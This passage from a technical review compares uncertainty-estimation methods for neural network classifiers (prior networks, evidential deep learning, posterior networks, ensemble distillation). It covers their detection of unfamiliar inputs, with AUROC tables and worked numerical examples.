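| LSUN | 91.4 | 90.9 | 89.3 | 94.6 |
| TinyImageNet | 88.7 | 89.2 | 86.9 | 94.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 87.2 | 87.5 | 85.7 | 95.8 |

The prior network did best on every test set, including three it was not trained on. This supports the premise that a network can generalise from its unfamiliar examples. However, its plain entropy did almost as well as its differential entropy, scoring 98.2%, 94.4% and 94.3% on the first three sets. CIFAR-10 has few ambiguous images, so the two measures should differ little.

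In 2019, Malinin and Gales compared the two losses with an ensemble of five networks, using mutual information throughout. They trained one group of networks on CIFAR-10 and another on CIFAR-100.

| Familiar dataset | Unfamiliar training set | Unfamiliar test set | Ensemble | Prior network, forward | Prior network, reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 89.5 | 97.8 | 98.2 |
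| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 93.2 | 91.6 | 95.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | 90.3 | 92.4 | 95.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | SVHN | 78.9 | – | 84.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | LSUN | 85.6 | – | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 76.5 | – | 57.8 |

The prior network trained with the reverse loss beat the ensemble in five of the six tests. In the sixth, its AUROC was only 57.8%, not far above chance. The result varied by 0.4 percentage points (two standard deviations) over five training runs, so the low score wasn't due to one unlucky run.

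### Why the CIFAR-10 test failed

Malinin and Gales attributed the failure to the classifier and the unfamiliar training data, not to the loss. They expected that a more accurate classifier would model the familiar data better, and that a different unfamiliar set would provide a better contrast.

The ensemble reached 76.5% on the same test, although it classified CIFAR-100 images only slightly better than the prior network did, so a weak classifier can't explain much of the gap. The unfamiliar set is the more likely cause. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 both come from the same collection of tiny images. TinyImageNet pictures are 64 pixels wide, and in the 2018 paper Malinin and Gales shrank them to 32 to match. TinyImageNet also shares some objects with CIFAR-100, such as bees and lawn mowers, so the subject of a picture doesn't always show which set it belongs to, but traces of the shrinking might.

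A network that learned to detect such traces would treat CIFAR-10 images as familiar. It would also easily recognize LSUN images as unfamiliar, since they are large photographs that have to be shrunk, and the tested network's AUROC on LSUN was 100.0%. Malinin and Gales didn't test this explanation, but it fits both results. Their 2018 network, trained with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar data, separated the two with an AUROC of 95.8%. So the two datasets are distinguishable, but training against TinyImageNet didn't teach the later network the difference. Malinin and Gales concluded that the choice of unfamiliar data needed further study.

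### Giving the same examples to other classifiers

The comparisons from 2018 and 2019 also have a confound. The ordinary networks, dropout networks and ensembles trained only on familiar images, while the prior networks also trained on a second dataset. The prior networks' advantage could come from the extra data or from the second-order distribution.

Nandy and colleagues separated the two by including outlier exposure, a method that Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich published in 2019. It trains an ordinary softmax classifier, with no second-order distribution, to give even probabilities on unfamiliar examples. The table shows some of their AUROC results. The score is the top probability for the ordinary network and outlier exposure, and mutual information for the prior networks. The last two columns use two versions of Nandy and colleagues' own loss. One pushes the concentrations for unfamiliar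 inputs below 1 (the corner target), and the other keeps them above 1 but lower than for familiar inputs.

| Familiar set → test set | Ordinary network | Outlier exposure | Reverse loss | New loss, above 1 | New loss, corners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → TinyImageNet | 88.9 | 98.2 | 97.8 | 98.0 | 99.0 |
| CIFAR-10 → LSUN | 90.3 | 98.4 | 98.7 | 98.3 | 99.3 |
| CIFAR-100 → TinyImageNet | 68.8 | 89.5 | 83.8 | 92.2 | 94.5 |
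| CIFAR-100 → LSUN | 72.5 | 92.2 | 89.3 | 95.0 | 96.5 |
| TinyImageNet → CIFAR-10 | 76.9 | 91.3 | 82.8 | 99.7 | 99.9 |
| TinyImageNet → CIFAR-100 | 73.6 | 89.5 | 82.5 | 99.5 | 99.6 |

Outlier exposure matched the reverse-loss prior network on CIFAR-10 and beat it on the two datasets with more classes. Most of the improvement over an ordinary network therefore came from the unfamiliar examples.

The second-order distribution did improve detection under the new loss. When separating CIFAR-100 from TinyImageNet, the corner-target network had an AUROC of 89.2% using its top probability, about the same as outlier exposure, and 94.5% using its mutual information. Outlier exposure trains only the differences between logits, whereas a prior network also trains their overall level, which gives it a second signal for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

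Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, point out that energy-based detectors already used this signal. These detectors are trained to give a low energy, $-\ln \sum_k e^{z_k}$, to familiar inputs and a high one to unfamiliar inputs. In a prior network, this energy is $-\ln \alpha_0$. With ten classes and $\beta = 100$, the target energies are −4.70 for familiar inputs and −2.30 for unfamiliar ones. Shen and colleagues conclude that prior networks and their relatives are better understood as energy-based detectors that use the Dirichlet for computational convenience.

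Nandy and colleagues also tested the two-class classifier that the formula for the ideal precision suggests, trained only to tell the familiar set from the unfamiliar one. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar set, it did about as well as their best prior network on four of five test sets and better on the fifth. When the CIFAR datasets swapped roles, it did much worse, scoring 84.8% on TinyImageNet against the prior network's 94.5%, and 65.4% on pictures of textures against 85.2%. The comparison slightly favours the prior network because they reported the best of several measures for it.

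The formula predicts the tie but not the difference. A likely reason for the difference is that the test images resemble neither training set, so the result depends on what else the network has learned. CIFAR-10 has only ten kinds of object, which a network can recognise without learning much about what makes a CIFAR-100 image familiar. The prior network also has to tell the hundred familiar classes apart, which may give it features that generalise better.

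### Many classes and the corner target

To illustrate the overlap that the corner target is meant to prevent, Nandy and colleagues compare a misclassified familiar image with concentrations (10, 10, 10) and an unfamiliar one with (3, 3, 3). The mutual information is 0.03 nats for the first and 0.1 for the second, but 0.84 for an unfamiliar image with concentrations (0.1, 0.1, 0.1).

The number of classes affects the mutual information more than the ambiguity does. The table gives the mutual information, in nats, for a network that exactly matches the reverse loss's targets with $\beta = 100$.

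| Classes | Clear familiar image | Image equally likely to be any class | Unfamiliar image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.035 | 0.040 | 0.374 |
| 100 | 0.209 | 0.227 | 0.418 |
| 200 | 0.280 | 0.296 | 0.420 |

With ten classes, the unfamiliar target has about ten times the mutual information of either familiar target. With 200 classes, it has only about one and a half times as much, even when the familiar image is perfectly clear. The wrong classes' concentrations then add up to 199, nearly twice the 101 for the correct class, so a small error in the network's output can put a familiar image on the wrong side of the threshold.

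A larger $\beta$ would widen the gap. Shen and colleagues varied the target strength from 10 to 10,000 in evidential networks trained on CIFAR-10, and detection generally improved as the strength increased. But Nandy and colleagues report that large values make the reverse loss difficult to optimise. They also tried a target of 0.1 for every class of an unfamiliar image within the reverse loss. This lowered the AUROC for distinguishing CIFAR-100 from TinyImageNet from 83.8% to 80.4%, because the network often produced some concentrations above 1 and others below it.

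The new loss avoids this problem. In the earlier results, most of the improvement came from this loss, which trains the mean and the spread separately, rather than from moving the mass to the corners. On CIFAR-100 against TinyImageNet, switching to the new loss raised the AUROC by 8.4 points, and moving the mass to the corners added another 2.3. On TinyImageNet against CIFAR-10, the gains were 16.9 and 0.2 points.

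AUROC depends only on how the scores are ranked, so Nandy and colleagues also measured how far apart they were. They fitted bell curves to two scores together, the top probability and a logarithm of the negated differential entropy. They then computed the KL divergence between the curve for misclassified images and the curve for unfamiliar ones. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar set and TinyImageNet as the test set, the divergence was 1.8 for the reverse loss and 44.5 for the corner target. Part of this increase comes from the corner target itself, because mass in the corners makes the differential entropy hugely negative.

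The corner target doesn't fully separate the two kinds of doubt, either. On CIFAR-10, its mutual information identified misclassified familiar images with an AUROC of 89.9%. A high value can therefore mean that an image is unfamiliar or that the network has misclassified a familiar one.

None of these results addresses the 2019 failure. Nandy and colleagues used CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar training set for their CIFAR-100 classifier, so they could not also use CIFAR-10 as an unseen test.

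### Differences between datasets and differences in meaning

These tests define an image as unfamiliar if it comes from another dataset, even if it shows something the classifier can name. In one of the 2018 tests, the unfamiliar images were handwritten digits from the Semeion collection, which differ from MNIST digits mainly in having no empty margin. The prior network separated them from MNIST digits with an AUROC of 99.7%, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary network. The paper reports this as a success, and it is one under the paper's definition of distributional uncertainty, but a post office would want the machine to read those digits, as it would the crossed 7.

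The same issue affects STL-10, one of Nandy and colleagues' test sets for CIFAR-10 classifiers. Nine of its ten classes, including cats, ships and trucks, are also in CIFAR-10. The two-class classifier had the highest AUROC on STL-10, 93.7%, compared with 85.3% for the corner-target prior network and 75.9% for an ordinary one. A higher score on this test set mostly means rejecting more pictures that the classifier could have labelled correctly. In a separate test of how reliable the predicted probabilities were, Nandy and colleagues counted every prediction on STL-10 as wrong, even when a cat was labelled "cat".

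The familiar and unfamiliar sets can also overlap in training. The unfamiliar set for the TinyImageNet classifier was a random selection from ImageNet, and TinyImageNet is a subset of ImageNet. Some pictures in the unfamiliar set therefore probably showed familiar kinds of object, and the network was trained to give uncertain predictions for them. This may explain why accuracy fell on TinyImageNet, where the corner-target network classified 59.4% of images correctly and outlier exposure 59.8%, compared with 62.5% for an ordinary network. On the CIFAR datasets, where the familiar and unfamiliar sets have no classes in common, the corner-target network was at least as accurate as an ordinary one.

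Li and colleagues' argument about cats and dogs applies here in a modified form. A prior network learns to distinguish its two training sets as well as its classes, and the features it uses to tell the sets apart can be margins, blur or resizing as easily as the content of the picture.

### Dependence on the architecture

If the loss doesn't determine the output away from both training sets, the output there should depend on the network's architecture. Malinin and Gales used variants of the VGG architecture for their image classifiers, and Nandy and colleagues used VGG-16, so none of these experiments could show such an effect.

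Shen and colleagues tested the reverse-loss prior network against Belief Matching, which uses essentially the same loss without the part for unfamiliar examples. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar set and mutual information as the measure, the prior network had much lower detection scores (out of 100, higher is better):

| Unfamiliar test set | Prior network | Belief Matching |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 68.2 | 96.9 |
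| Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) | 75.6 | 92.3 |
| TinyImageNet | 69.3 | 85.3 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 73.6 | 98.2 |

The prior network's scores also varied far more between runs, by 7.5 points on SVHN compared with 0.8 for Belief Matching. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar set, the prior network did slightly better on SVHN and clothing, much better on corrupted images and worse on TinyImageNet.

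These results differ sharply from the near-perfect separation of CIFAR-10 and SVHN that Malinin and Gales reported. To find out why, Shen and colleagues ran an ablation, changing one part of a method at a time, and found that methods trained on unfamiliar data are sensitive to the choice of architecture. A detection score from one architecture is therefore weak evidence of how well another will perform, even when both networks train on the same familiar and unfamiliar images.

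## Methods that need no unfamiliar examples

A prior network depends on the unfamiliar examples its designers choose, and a set that works for one classifier may fail for another. Three other methods set the spread of the second-order distribution without such examples. Evidential deep learning penalises support for wrong classes, posterior networks count nearby training data, and ensemble distribution distillation reproduces the disagreement among several networks.

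### Concentrations as evidence

Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, built a classifier that outputs a Dirichlet, in the same year as the first prior network. They borrowed their reading of it from subjective logic, a formalism in which an opinion can leave some of its weight uncommitted. The evidence for class $k$ is $e_k = \alpha_k - 1$, and it determines a belief $b_k$ in each class and a remainder $u$:

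$$b_k = \frac{e_k}{\alpha_0}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{\alpha_0}, \qquad u + \sum_k b_k = 1$$

In their ten-class example, 40 units of evidence for one class give Dirichlet concentrations of (41, 1, …, 1) and a precision of 50. The belief in that class is 0.8, and the remaining 0.2 is the uncommitted mass $u$. Without any evidence, the Dirichlet is flat and $u$ is 1. Later papers call $u$ the vacuity, and for a given number of classes it depends only on the precision.

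The network has a ReLU in place of the softmax, so evidence can't be negative and no concentration can fall below 1. The loss is the expected squared distance between the label, written as a vector $y$ with a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere, and a class-probability vector drawn from the Dirichlet. It splits into an error and a variance:

$$L = \sum_k \Big[(y_k - m_k)^2 + \frac{m_k(1-m_k)}{\alpha_0+1}\Big]$$

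For an image of the first of three classes, the loss is 0.833 for the flat Dirichlet and 0.001 for the Dirichlet with parameters (100, 1, 1). Sensoy and colleagues also tried two losses based on logarithms, but these produced excessive belief and made training less stable.

Adding evidence can always lower this loss, because scaling up all the concentrations leaves the mean unchanged and shrinks the variance. Sensoy and colleagues therefore added a penalty that resets the correct class's concentration to 1 and measures the KL divergence from the resulting Dirichlet to the flat one. For an output of (100, 1, 1), the penalty is zero if the first class is correct and 6.6 nats if another class is. The penalty's weight rises from 0 to 1 over the first ten passes through the training data, so that the network doesn't settle on a flat output for images it could still learn to classify.

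On MNIST the network was 99.3% accurate, compared with 99.4% for an ordinary network. When Sensoy and colleagues tested it on letters instead of digits, its predictions were closer to maximum entropy than those of dropout, an ensemble and several Bayesian networks. When they gradually rotated a 1, the network's uncertainty rose sharply after about 50 degrees, while an ordinary network classified the digit with high confidence as a 2 and then as a 5. But the comparison on letters used total entropy, so it couldn't show whether the method distinguishes an unfamiliar letter from an ambiguous digit.

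### What the penalty does to an ambiguous digit

Davies, Cerutti and colleagues (2023) give good reasons to doubt that it does. In *Knowledge from Uncertainty in Evidential Deep Learning*, they argue that the penalty removes evidence wherever the training classes overlap, which mixes data uncertainty with ignorance. Kaplan is a co-author of both papers.

The table shows the effect for the digits 1, 4 and 7. It gives the concentrations that minimise the full evidential loss, with the penalty at its final weight of 1, and those that minimise the reverse loss of a prior network with $\beta = 99$.

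| Input | Evidential loss | Vacuity | Reverse loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, always labelled 1 | First concentration grows without limit | Tends to 0 | (100, 1, 1) |
| Familiar, labelled 1 in 90% of cases, 4 in 5% and 7 in 5% | (5.9, 1, 1) | 0.38 | (90.1, 5.95, 5.95) |
| Familiar, labelled 1 in half of cases and 7 in half | (1.25, 1, 1.25) | 0.86 | (50.5, 1, 50.5) |
| Unfamiliar | Not determined | – | (1, 1, 1) |

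For the smudged digit, the evidential loss is minimized by a Dirichlet that is almost flat, however many similar smudges the training set contains. With either label, the loss penalizes evidence for the other digit as misleading, so having hardly any evidence at all gives the lowest loss.

Davies and colleagues also found that the precision could reveal an input's class, which a measure of ignorance shouldn't do. In text classifiers built on a language model, it sometimes predicted the class as accurately as the classifier. They attribute this to some classes being harder to classify, which lowers the evidence across those classes. The effect was weak or absent in prior networks and a later evidential method, which both train on unfamiliar examples.

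The last row of the table shows the more basic problem. The squared error and the penalty are both sums over training images, so neither constrains the output for the vav. The penalty pulls the evidence for wrong classes toward a flat Dirichlet only on familiar images. Far from the training data, the evidence for a class can grow without limit, as an ordinary network's logits do, so an unfamiliar input may get a sharp Dirichlet.

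### Counting nearby training examples

Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann (2020), in *Posterior Network*, wanted the output to become flat far from the data by construction. Their network first compresses an image into a short list of features $z$, typically six numbers. A separate density model for each class then estimates how thickly that class's training images lie around $z$. With $N_c$ training images in class $c$, the concentrations are

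$$\alpha_c = 1 + N_c\, p(z \mid c)$$

The 1 is the flat prior. The second term is a pseudo-count, the number of class $c$ training images per unit volume near $z$.

Suppose there are two features and 1,000 training images each of the digits 1, 4 and 7. The densities below are invented, but the other columns follow from them.

| Input | Density under 1, 4 and 7 | Concentrations | Mutual information (nats) |
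|---|---|---|---|
| Clear 1 | 0.1, 0, 0 | (101, 1, 1) | 0.008 |
| Smudged digit | 0.05, 0, 0.05 | (51, 1, 51) | 0.009 |
| Vav | 0.0001, 0, 0.0001 | (1.1, 1, 1.1) | 0.252 |

The formula gives the three inputs the shapes that Malinin and Gales wanted, without needing a foreign letter as a training example. Unlike a prior network's hand-set target, it also depends on the size of the training set. For example, a rare tumour with five training photographs and a density of 0.1 would get a pseudo-count of only 0.5.

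A density has to integrate to 1, so the pseudo-counts for a class integrate to $N_c$ over the whole feature space. Charpentier and colleagues call this a certainty budget, because a high density near the training data forces a low one elsewhere. A prior network has no such limit, so it can output a precision of a million everywhere.

Charpentier and colleagues use normalizing flows as their density models, which turn a simple bell curve into a more complicated shape through a series of invertible steps. They train the feature network and the flows together, using the expected cross-entropy minus $10^{-5}$ times the differential entropy of the Dirichlet. This is equivalent to the reverse loss for familiar examples with $\beta$ = 100,000, so the important difference is the budget. When they removed the density model on a dataset of electric motor measurements, the detection score for two held-out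 classes fell from 88.7 to 31.2.

That score is the area under the precision–recall curve. A perfect score is 100, and the chance level depends on the relative sizes of the two groups. The next table gives this score for networks trained on MNIST. One prior network used random noise as its unfamiliar examples, and the other used pictures of clothing. In the last two rows, the pixel values run from 0 to 255, though the networks were trained on values from 0 to 1.

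| Unfamiliar test set | Prior network, noise | Prior network, clothing | Posterior network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese characters | 53.8 | 78.1 | 94.6 |
| Clothing | 72.2 | 100.0 | 97.2 |
| Japanese characters, unscaled | 8.9 | 9.1 | 100.0 |
| Clothing, unscaled | 9.0 | 87.5 | 100.0 |

On the unscaled images, which are very far from the training data, the prior networks were mostly more certain than on real digits. The posterior network performed best in every comparison except the one with clothing images, where one prior network had trained on the same kind of image.

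The comparison on CIFAR-10 is less convincing. With house numbers as the unfamiliar test images, the posterior network scored 77.7 and a reverse-loss prior network scored 49.4, but the prior network classified only 64.8% of the CIFAR-10 images correctly. Malinin and Gales had reached 92.5% with a similar architecture. Charpentier and colleagues trained on less of the data and used noise as the unfamiliar training examples, so their prior network was a weak baseline.

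### Densities in many dimensions

The size of a pseudo-count depends on the number of features. For a class with 6,000 training images whose features follow a standard bell curve in every direction, the pseudo-count at the centre is 955 with two features, 24 with six and about one billionth with 32. In 32 dimensions, the images are spread over so much volume that even the most typical one has practically no neighbours, so the Dirichlet is flat for both familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

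Training can compensate by pulling each class into a tighter cluster, but this makes the counts depend on an arbitrary scale. Halving every distance in a six-dimensional space multiplies all the densities by 64. Charpentier and colleagues had to standardise the features before the density model, a step called batch normalization. When they fitted the flows to an already trained network, accuracy on the motor data was 98% with this step and 15% without it. Their explanation is that standardised features are more likely to fall where the density isn't zero.

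They tested 2, 6, 10 and 32 features on two datasets, and performance dropped at 32 on both. They recommend using no more features than there are classes. But a few features chosen to separate the digits may not separate digits from anything else. If the features capture only a vertical stroke with a hook at the top, the vav will have nearly the same features as the 1s, and the density there is high. No density model can then tell them apart, because its input no longer contains the difference.

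### One density and an ordinary classifier

Carlotti, Gligić and Farahi (2026), in *Density-Informed Pseudo-Counts for Calibrated Evidential Deep Learning*, factor the pseudo-count differently. With $n$ training images in total, they use

$$\alpha_c = 1 + n\, p(x)\, p(c \mid x)$$

By Bayes' rule, $n\,p(x)\,p(c \mid x)$ equals $N_c\,p(x \mid c)$ when the class shares match the training set, so this formula is the same as the posterior network's if the estimates are perfect and taken in the same space. In practice, it differs by needing only one overall density and an ordinary classifier, and one can train the two separately. The classifier can even be a random forest, which wouldn't work if the whole system were trained with gradients.

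They had proved that in a version of evidential deep learning that uses cross-entropy, the vacuity on the training data is $K/(K+\nu)$, where $\nu$ is a constant chosen by hand. When they trained such a network on 100,000 points from two well-separated clusters, the vacuity was 0.667 with $\nu = 1$ and 0.020 with $\nu = 100$, matching the formula. They meant to fix this flaw by multiplying by $n$ and a density, which would replace $\nu$ with something the data determine.

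For MNIST they fitted a flow to the raw pixels. They fitted bell curves to the 640 features of a trained classifier for CIFAR-10, and to 32 features for a set of astronomical spectra. The spectra came from galaxies and quasars, with stars as the unfamiliar class. The table gives the AUROC, averaged over four runs.

| Familiar → unfamiliar | Evidential | Posterior network | Density-informed | Ensemble of five |
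|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST → Japanese characters | 91.2 | 96.0 | 100.0 | 98.3 |
| MNIST → Omniglot | 92.0 | 99.4 | 100.0 | 99.7 |
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-100 | 75.9 | 76.9 | 90.0 | 90.7 |
| CIFAR-10 → house numbers | 75.2 | 77.6 | 96.6 | 96.3 |
| Galaxies and quasars → stars | 49.3 | 53.2 | 67.9 | 74.3 |

With a single network, the density-informed method roughly matches an ensemble on images but does worse on the spectra. Part of its lead over the posterior network probably comes from better features, because on CIFAR-10 the posterior network kept its own, smaller architecture and classified 81.7% of images correctly, against 95.0% for the density-informed method. The evidential network used the same architecture as the density-informed method, but its accuracy varied widely between runs, averaging 75.4% with a standard deviation of 15 points.

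Detection depended entirely on the density. Removing it lowered the AUROC to about 50%, whereas removing the classifier or the factor $n$ left the AUROC almost unchanged. The Dirichlet is useful here for combining the two models into one prediction. On unfamiliar images it moves the probabilities towards an even split, and Carlotti and colleagues measured the squared distance that remained. This was 0.001 for Japanese characters, compared with 0.609 for the ensemble, 0.11 against 0.42 for house numbers, and 0.33 against 0.52 for CIFAR-100.

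A plausible cause of the weaker results on CIFAR-10 is how the method computes the density. Log-densities of images can be below −1,000, and a computer rounds $e^{-1000}$ to zero. Carlotti and colleagues therefore standardise the log-densities by subtracting the training average and dividing by the standard deviation. After exponentiation, an image of average log-density gets a "density" of 1 and a pseudo-count of $n$, which is 40,000 for CIFAR-10. The pseudo-count falls to 1 only when the log-density is 10.6 standard deviations below average. Many CIFAR-100 images are much closer to the average than that, so their pseudo-counts stay well above 1 and the classifier remains confident.

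These numbers are therefore no longer counts of nearby examples. Carlotti and colleagues prove that the distribution concentrates on the true label probabilities as the training set grows, but their proof requires the density estimate to converge to the true density, and a standardised estimate doesn't. The size of the numbers is arbitrary, but the ranking they produce is robust to rescaling, since multiplying the density by factors from 0.1 to 10 left the AUROC figures almost unchanged.

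### Copying an ensemble

The third method takes the spread from networks that already disagree. Malinin, Mlodozeniec and Gales (2019), in *Ensemble Distribution Distillation*, first train an ensemble on the labelled data. They then run every training image through its $M$ members and store the $M$ class-probability vectors. Finally, they train a single prior network to give those vectors a high density:

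$$L = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \ln \mathrm{Dir}\big(\pi^{(m)} \mid \alpha\big)$$

Ordinary distillation copies only the ensemble's average prediction, so it loses the mutual information. The new version keeps an estimate of it and predicts with one pass through one network.

Up to a constant, this loss is the forward KL divergence from the ensemble's predictions to the network's Dirichlet. This direction suits the task because the stored vectors are samples of the distribution that the Dirichlet should describe. It failed in the 2018 prior network, where the targets were artificial peaks. If ten networks all output (0.5, 0, 0.5) for the smudge, the target is a single cluster at the midpoint of a side, and a Dirichlet that covers it gives the right answer. The reverse divergence would be harder to use because it requires the target's density at every point of the simplex, which ten stored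 vectors don't provide.

Training is still difficult at first because the untrained network's Dirichlet has most of its mass near the centre of the simplex, while the ensemble's predictions on training images cluster near the corners. Malinin and colleagues therefore divide the logits of both by a temperature above 1, which moves the two distributions closer together, and gradually lower the temperature to 1. They found this essential on images.

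Their first test used three interleaved spirals of points, one per class, and an ensemble of 100 networks. The copy had an error rate of 12.5%, close to the ensemble's 12.4% and below the 13.2% of an average member. Near the spirals, it also separated data uncertainty from epistemic uncertainty correctly. Farther away, its uncertainty was low in some regions where the ensemble's was high, because the training points contained no information about the ensemble's behaviour there.

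Malinin and colleagues filled these gaps by sampling a ring of distant points and adding the ensemble's predictions for them to the training data. So the method can need extra inputs, but they don't need labels, and nobody has to decide which are unfamiliar. If the ensemble's members agree on an extra input, the copy learns to assign it low uncertainty.

### Results against the full ensemble

For the experiments on photographs, Malinin and colleagues again used an ensemble of 100 networks. The extra images came from CIFAR-100 for the CIFAR-10 classifier and from CIFAR-10 for the other two classifiers. A reverse-loss prior network used the same images as unfamiliar examples. Calibration error is the average gap between a network's confidence and the share of its answers that are correct. All figures are percentages.

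| Familiar dataset | Measure | One network | Ensemble | Copy | Copy, extra images | Prior network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Error rate | 8.0 | 6.2 | 7.3 | 6.9 | 7.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Calibration error | 2.2 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 12.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | Error rate | 30.4 | 26.3 | 27.9 | 28.0 | 28.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | Calibration error | 9.3 | 1.2 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 37.9 |
| TinyImageNet | Error rate | 41.8 | 36.6 | 37.6 | 37.3 | 40.0 |
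| TinyImageNet | Calibration error | 18.3 | 3.8 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 39.1 |

Without extra images, the copy kept about 40% of the ensemble's gain in accuracy on CIFAR-10, 60% on CIFAR-100 and 80% on TinyImageNet. Malinin and colleagues suspect that the flat target for the extra images causes the prior network's poor calibration. If they kept $\beta$ at 100, the target for familiar images also contributes, because on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, which have many classes, it caps the top probability well below the network's accuracy.

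For detecting unfamiliar images, the table gives the AUROC of the single network's entropy and of the other models' mutual information.

| Familiar → unfamiliar | One network | Ensemble | Copy | Copy, extra images | Prior network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → LSUN | 91.3 | 94.4 | 92.2 | 93.8 | 95.8 |
| CIFAR-10 → TinyImageNet | 88.9 | 91.4 | 88.8 | 90.6 | 95.8 |
| CIFAR-100 → LSUN | 75.6 | 88.4 | 83.8 | 86.5 | 73.8 |
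| CIFAR-100 → TinyImageNet | 70.5 | 81.7 | 77.2 | 80.5 | 72.7 |
| TinyImageNet → LSUN | 67.5 | 69.3 | 70.4 | 70.3 | 59.5 |
| TinyImageNet → CIFAR-100 | 71.7 | 78.8 | 76.7 | 75.3 | 100.0 |

The copy usually scores between the single network and the ensemble, and the extra images bring its scores closer to the ensemble's on both CIFAR datasets. The prior network's scores vary much more. It scored 100.0% when the test images came from the same collection as its unfamiliar examples, but did worse than an ordinary network's entropy on two of the other tests.

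The copy is also wider than the original. In the earlier example, five networks gave cat, dog and fox probabilities of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and five gave (0.1, 0.8, 0.1). The Dirichlet that minimises the distillation loss for these ten networks has concentrations of about (1.13, 1.13, 0.63). Its mean probability for fox is 22%, although every network gave 10%. Data uncertainty rises from 0.64 to 0.80 nats, and mutual information falls slightly, from 0.31 to 0.27. On real unfamiliar images, Malinin and colleagues found that the copy overstated total, data and epistemic uncertainty. They think this happens because the ensemble's predictions form shapes that a Dirichlet can't match, such as crescents or several clusters, and the forward divergence makes the Dirichlet stretch to cover them. This hardly affects how images rank by uncertainty, but the copy's uncertainty values can't be used as estimates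 of the ensemble's.

The ensemble's members also agree more on images they have trained on than on new ones, so the stored predictions understate how much they disagree on new ones. When all the members confidently make the same mistake, as with the letter I that looks like a 1, the copy learns to make it confidently too. The method saves computation only at prediction time, because it still requires training the whole ensemble first.

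### Predicting numbers instead of classes

A network that predicts a number, such as the distance to an object, usually outputs a mean $\mu$ and a variance for the noise. *Regression Prior Networks* replaces the Dirichlet with a distribution over both, the Normal-Wishart. It is easiest to follow for a single number, with $\Lambda$ as the inverse of the noise variance. The Wishart part describes the uncertainty about $\Lambda$. Given $\Lambda$, the mean follows a normal distribution with variance $1/(\kappa\Lambda)$, where $\kappa$ is an output of the network that plays a similar role to the Dirichlet's precision. The variance of the prediction then splits into two parts:

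$$\mathrm{Var}[y] = \underbrace{\mathrm{E}[1/\Lambda]}_{\text{data}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{E}[1/\Lambda]/\kappa}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

If the expected noise variance is 0.04 square metres, the epistemic part is 0.0004 when $\kappa$ is 100 and 0.08 when $\kappa$ is 0.5. As with the Dirichlet, one can train such a network with the reverse loss and unfamiliar examples, or with the forward loss by copying an ensemble.

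Malinin and his co-authors tested both on depth estimation, in which a network predicts the distance to every pixel of a photograph. They used two datasets, NYU, which shows indoor rooms, and KITTI, which shows roads from a moving car. On KITTI, the root-mean-square error was 3.55 metres for a single network, 3.36 for an ensemble of five and 3.37 for the copy. Mutual information from the copy also detected pictures of bedrooms and churches better than the ensemble's measures of disagreement did.

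The reverse loss gave the best detection on KITTI but failed on the indoor photographs. The researchers found it hard to say what should count as unfamiliar for depth estimation, and used each dataset as the unfamiliar examples for the other. They suspect that estimating depth and telling the datasets apart interfere with each other, since the first depends on local details and the second on the whole scene.

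The road experiment also showed that variance can be a misleading score. After cropping and scaling, the bedrooms and churches looked much closer to the camera than a typical road, so the networks predicted short distances for them. Short distances come with small variances in square metres. A single network's total variance was therefore almost always lower for the unfamiliar pictures than for the roads, giving an AUROC of about 2%. Mutual information doesn't depend on the units and largely avoids this problem.

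Deep evidential regression, which adapts evidential deep learning to predict numbers, failed on KITTI for a related reason. Its penalty reduces the evidence in proportion to the prediction error, and errors in metres are small for nearby objects. The network learned to associate short distances with strong evidence, so it treated the close-up bedrooms and churches as familiar. *Regression Prior Networks* describes another risk of this penalty. If a network fits its training data perfectly, there are no errors to penalise, so nothing limits the evidence it assigns.

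## Whether the learned spread measures ignorance

If the spread of a second-order distribution measures ignorance, it should be large after a few examples and shrink as more arrive. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) stated this as two conditions for a faithful second-order prediction. First, its expected uncertainty must never rise as the training sample grows, and must fall at some point. Second, with unlimited data, all of its mass must be on the true class probabilities.

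They tested the conditions on a coin, which is equivalent to classification with two classes and one input. Every flip is a label for that input, so all the data are evidence about one unknown number, the probability of heads. Images are harder because most appear in the training set only once.

Bayes' rule meets both conditions. With two classes, the Dirichlet is called a Beta distribution, and Beta(1, 1) is flat. Starting from Beta(1, 1), each coin flip adds 1 to the concentration of the side that comes up. Five heads in ten flips give Beta(6, 6), and the standard deviation of the probability of heads is then 0.139. After 5,000 heads in 10,000 flips, the distribution is Beta(5001, 5001) and the standard deviation is 0.005.

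### Why averaged losses reward false certainty

Evidential deep learning and posterior networks score a second-order distribution by averaging an ordinary loss over the class-probability vectors drawn from it. With cross-entropy, the score for label $y$ is the average of $-\ln \pi_y$. Bengs and colleagues prove that, whatever the sample size, some distribution with all its mass on one vector minimises such a score. The proof assumes only that the ordinary loss is convex, as cross-entropy and squared error are.

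The reason is that spreading out costs more than it gains. If the probability of heads is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.6, the average loss on a head is (0.916 + 0.511)/2, or 0.714 nats. Settling on 0.5 costs 0.693. For ten flips with five heads, the average losses are as follows:

| Prediction | Average loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| Flat, Beta(1, 1) | 1.000 |
| Bayes' rule after ten flips, Beta(6, 6) | 0.737 |
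| Beta(51, 51) | 0.698 |
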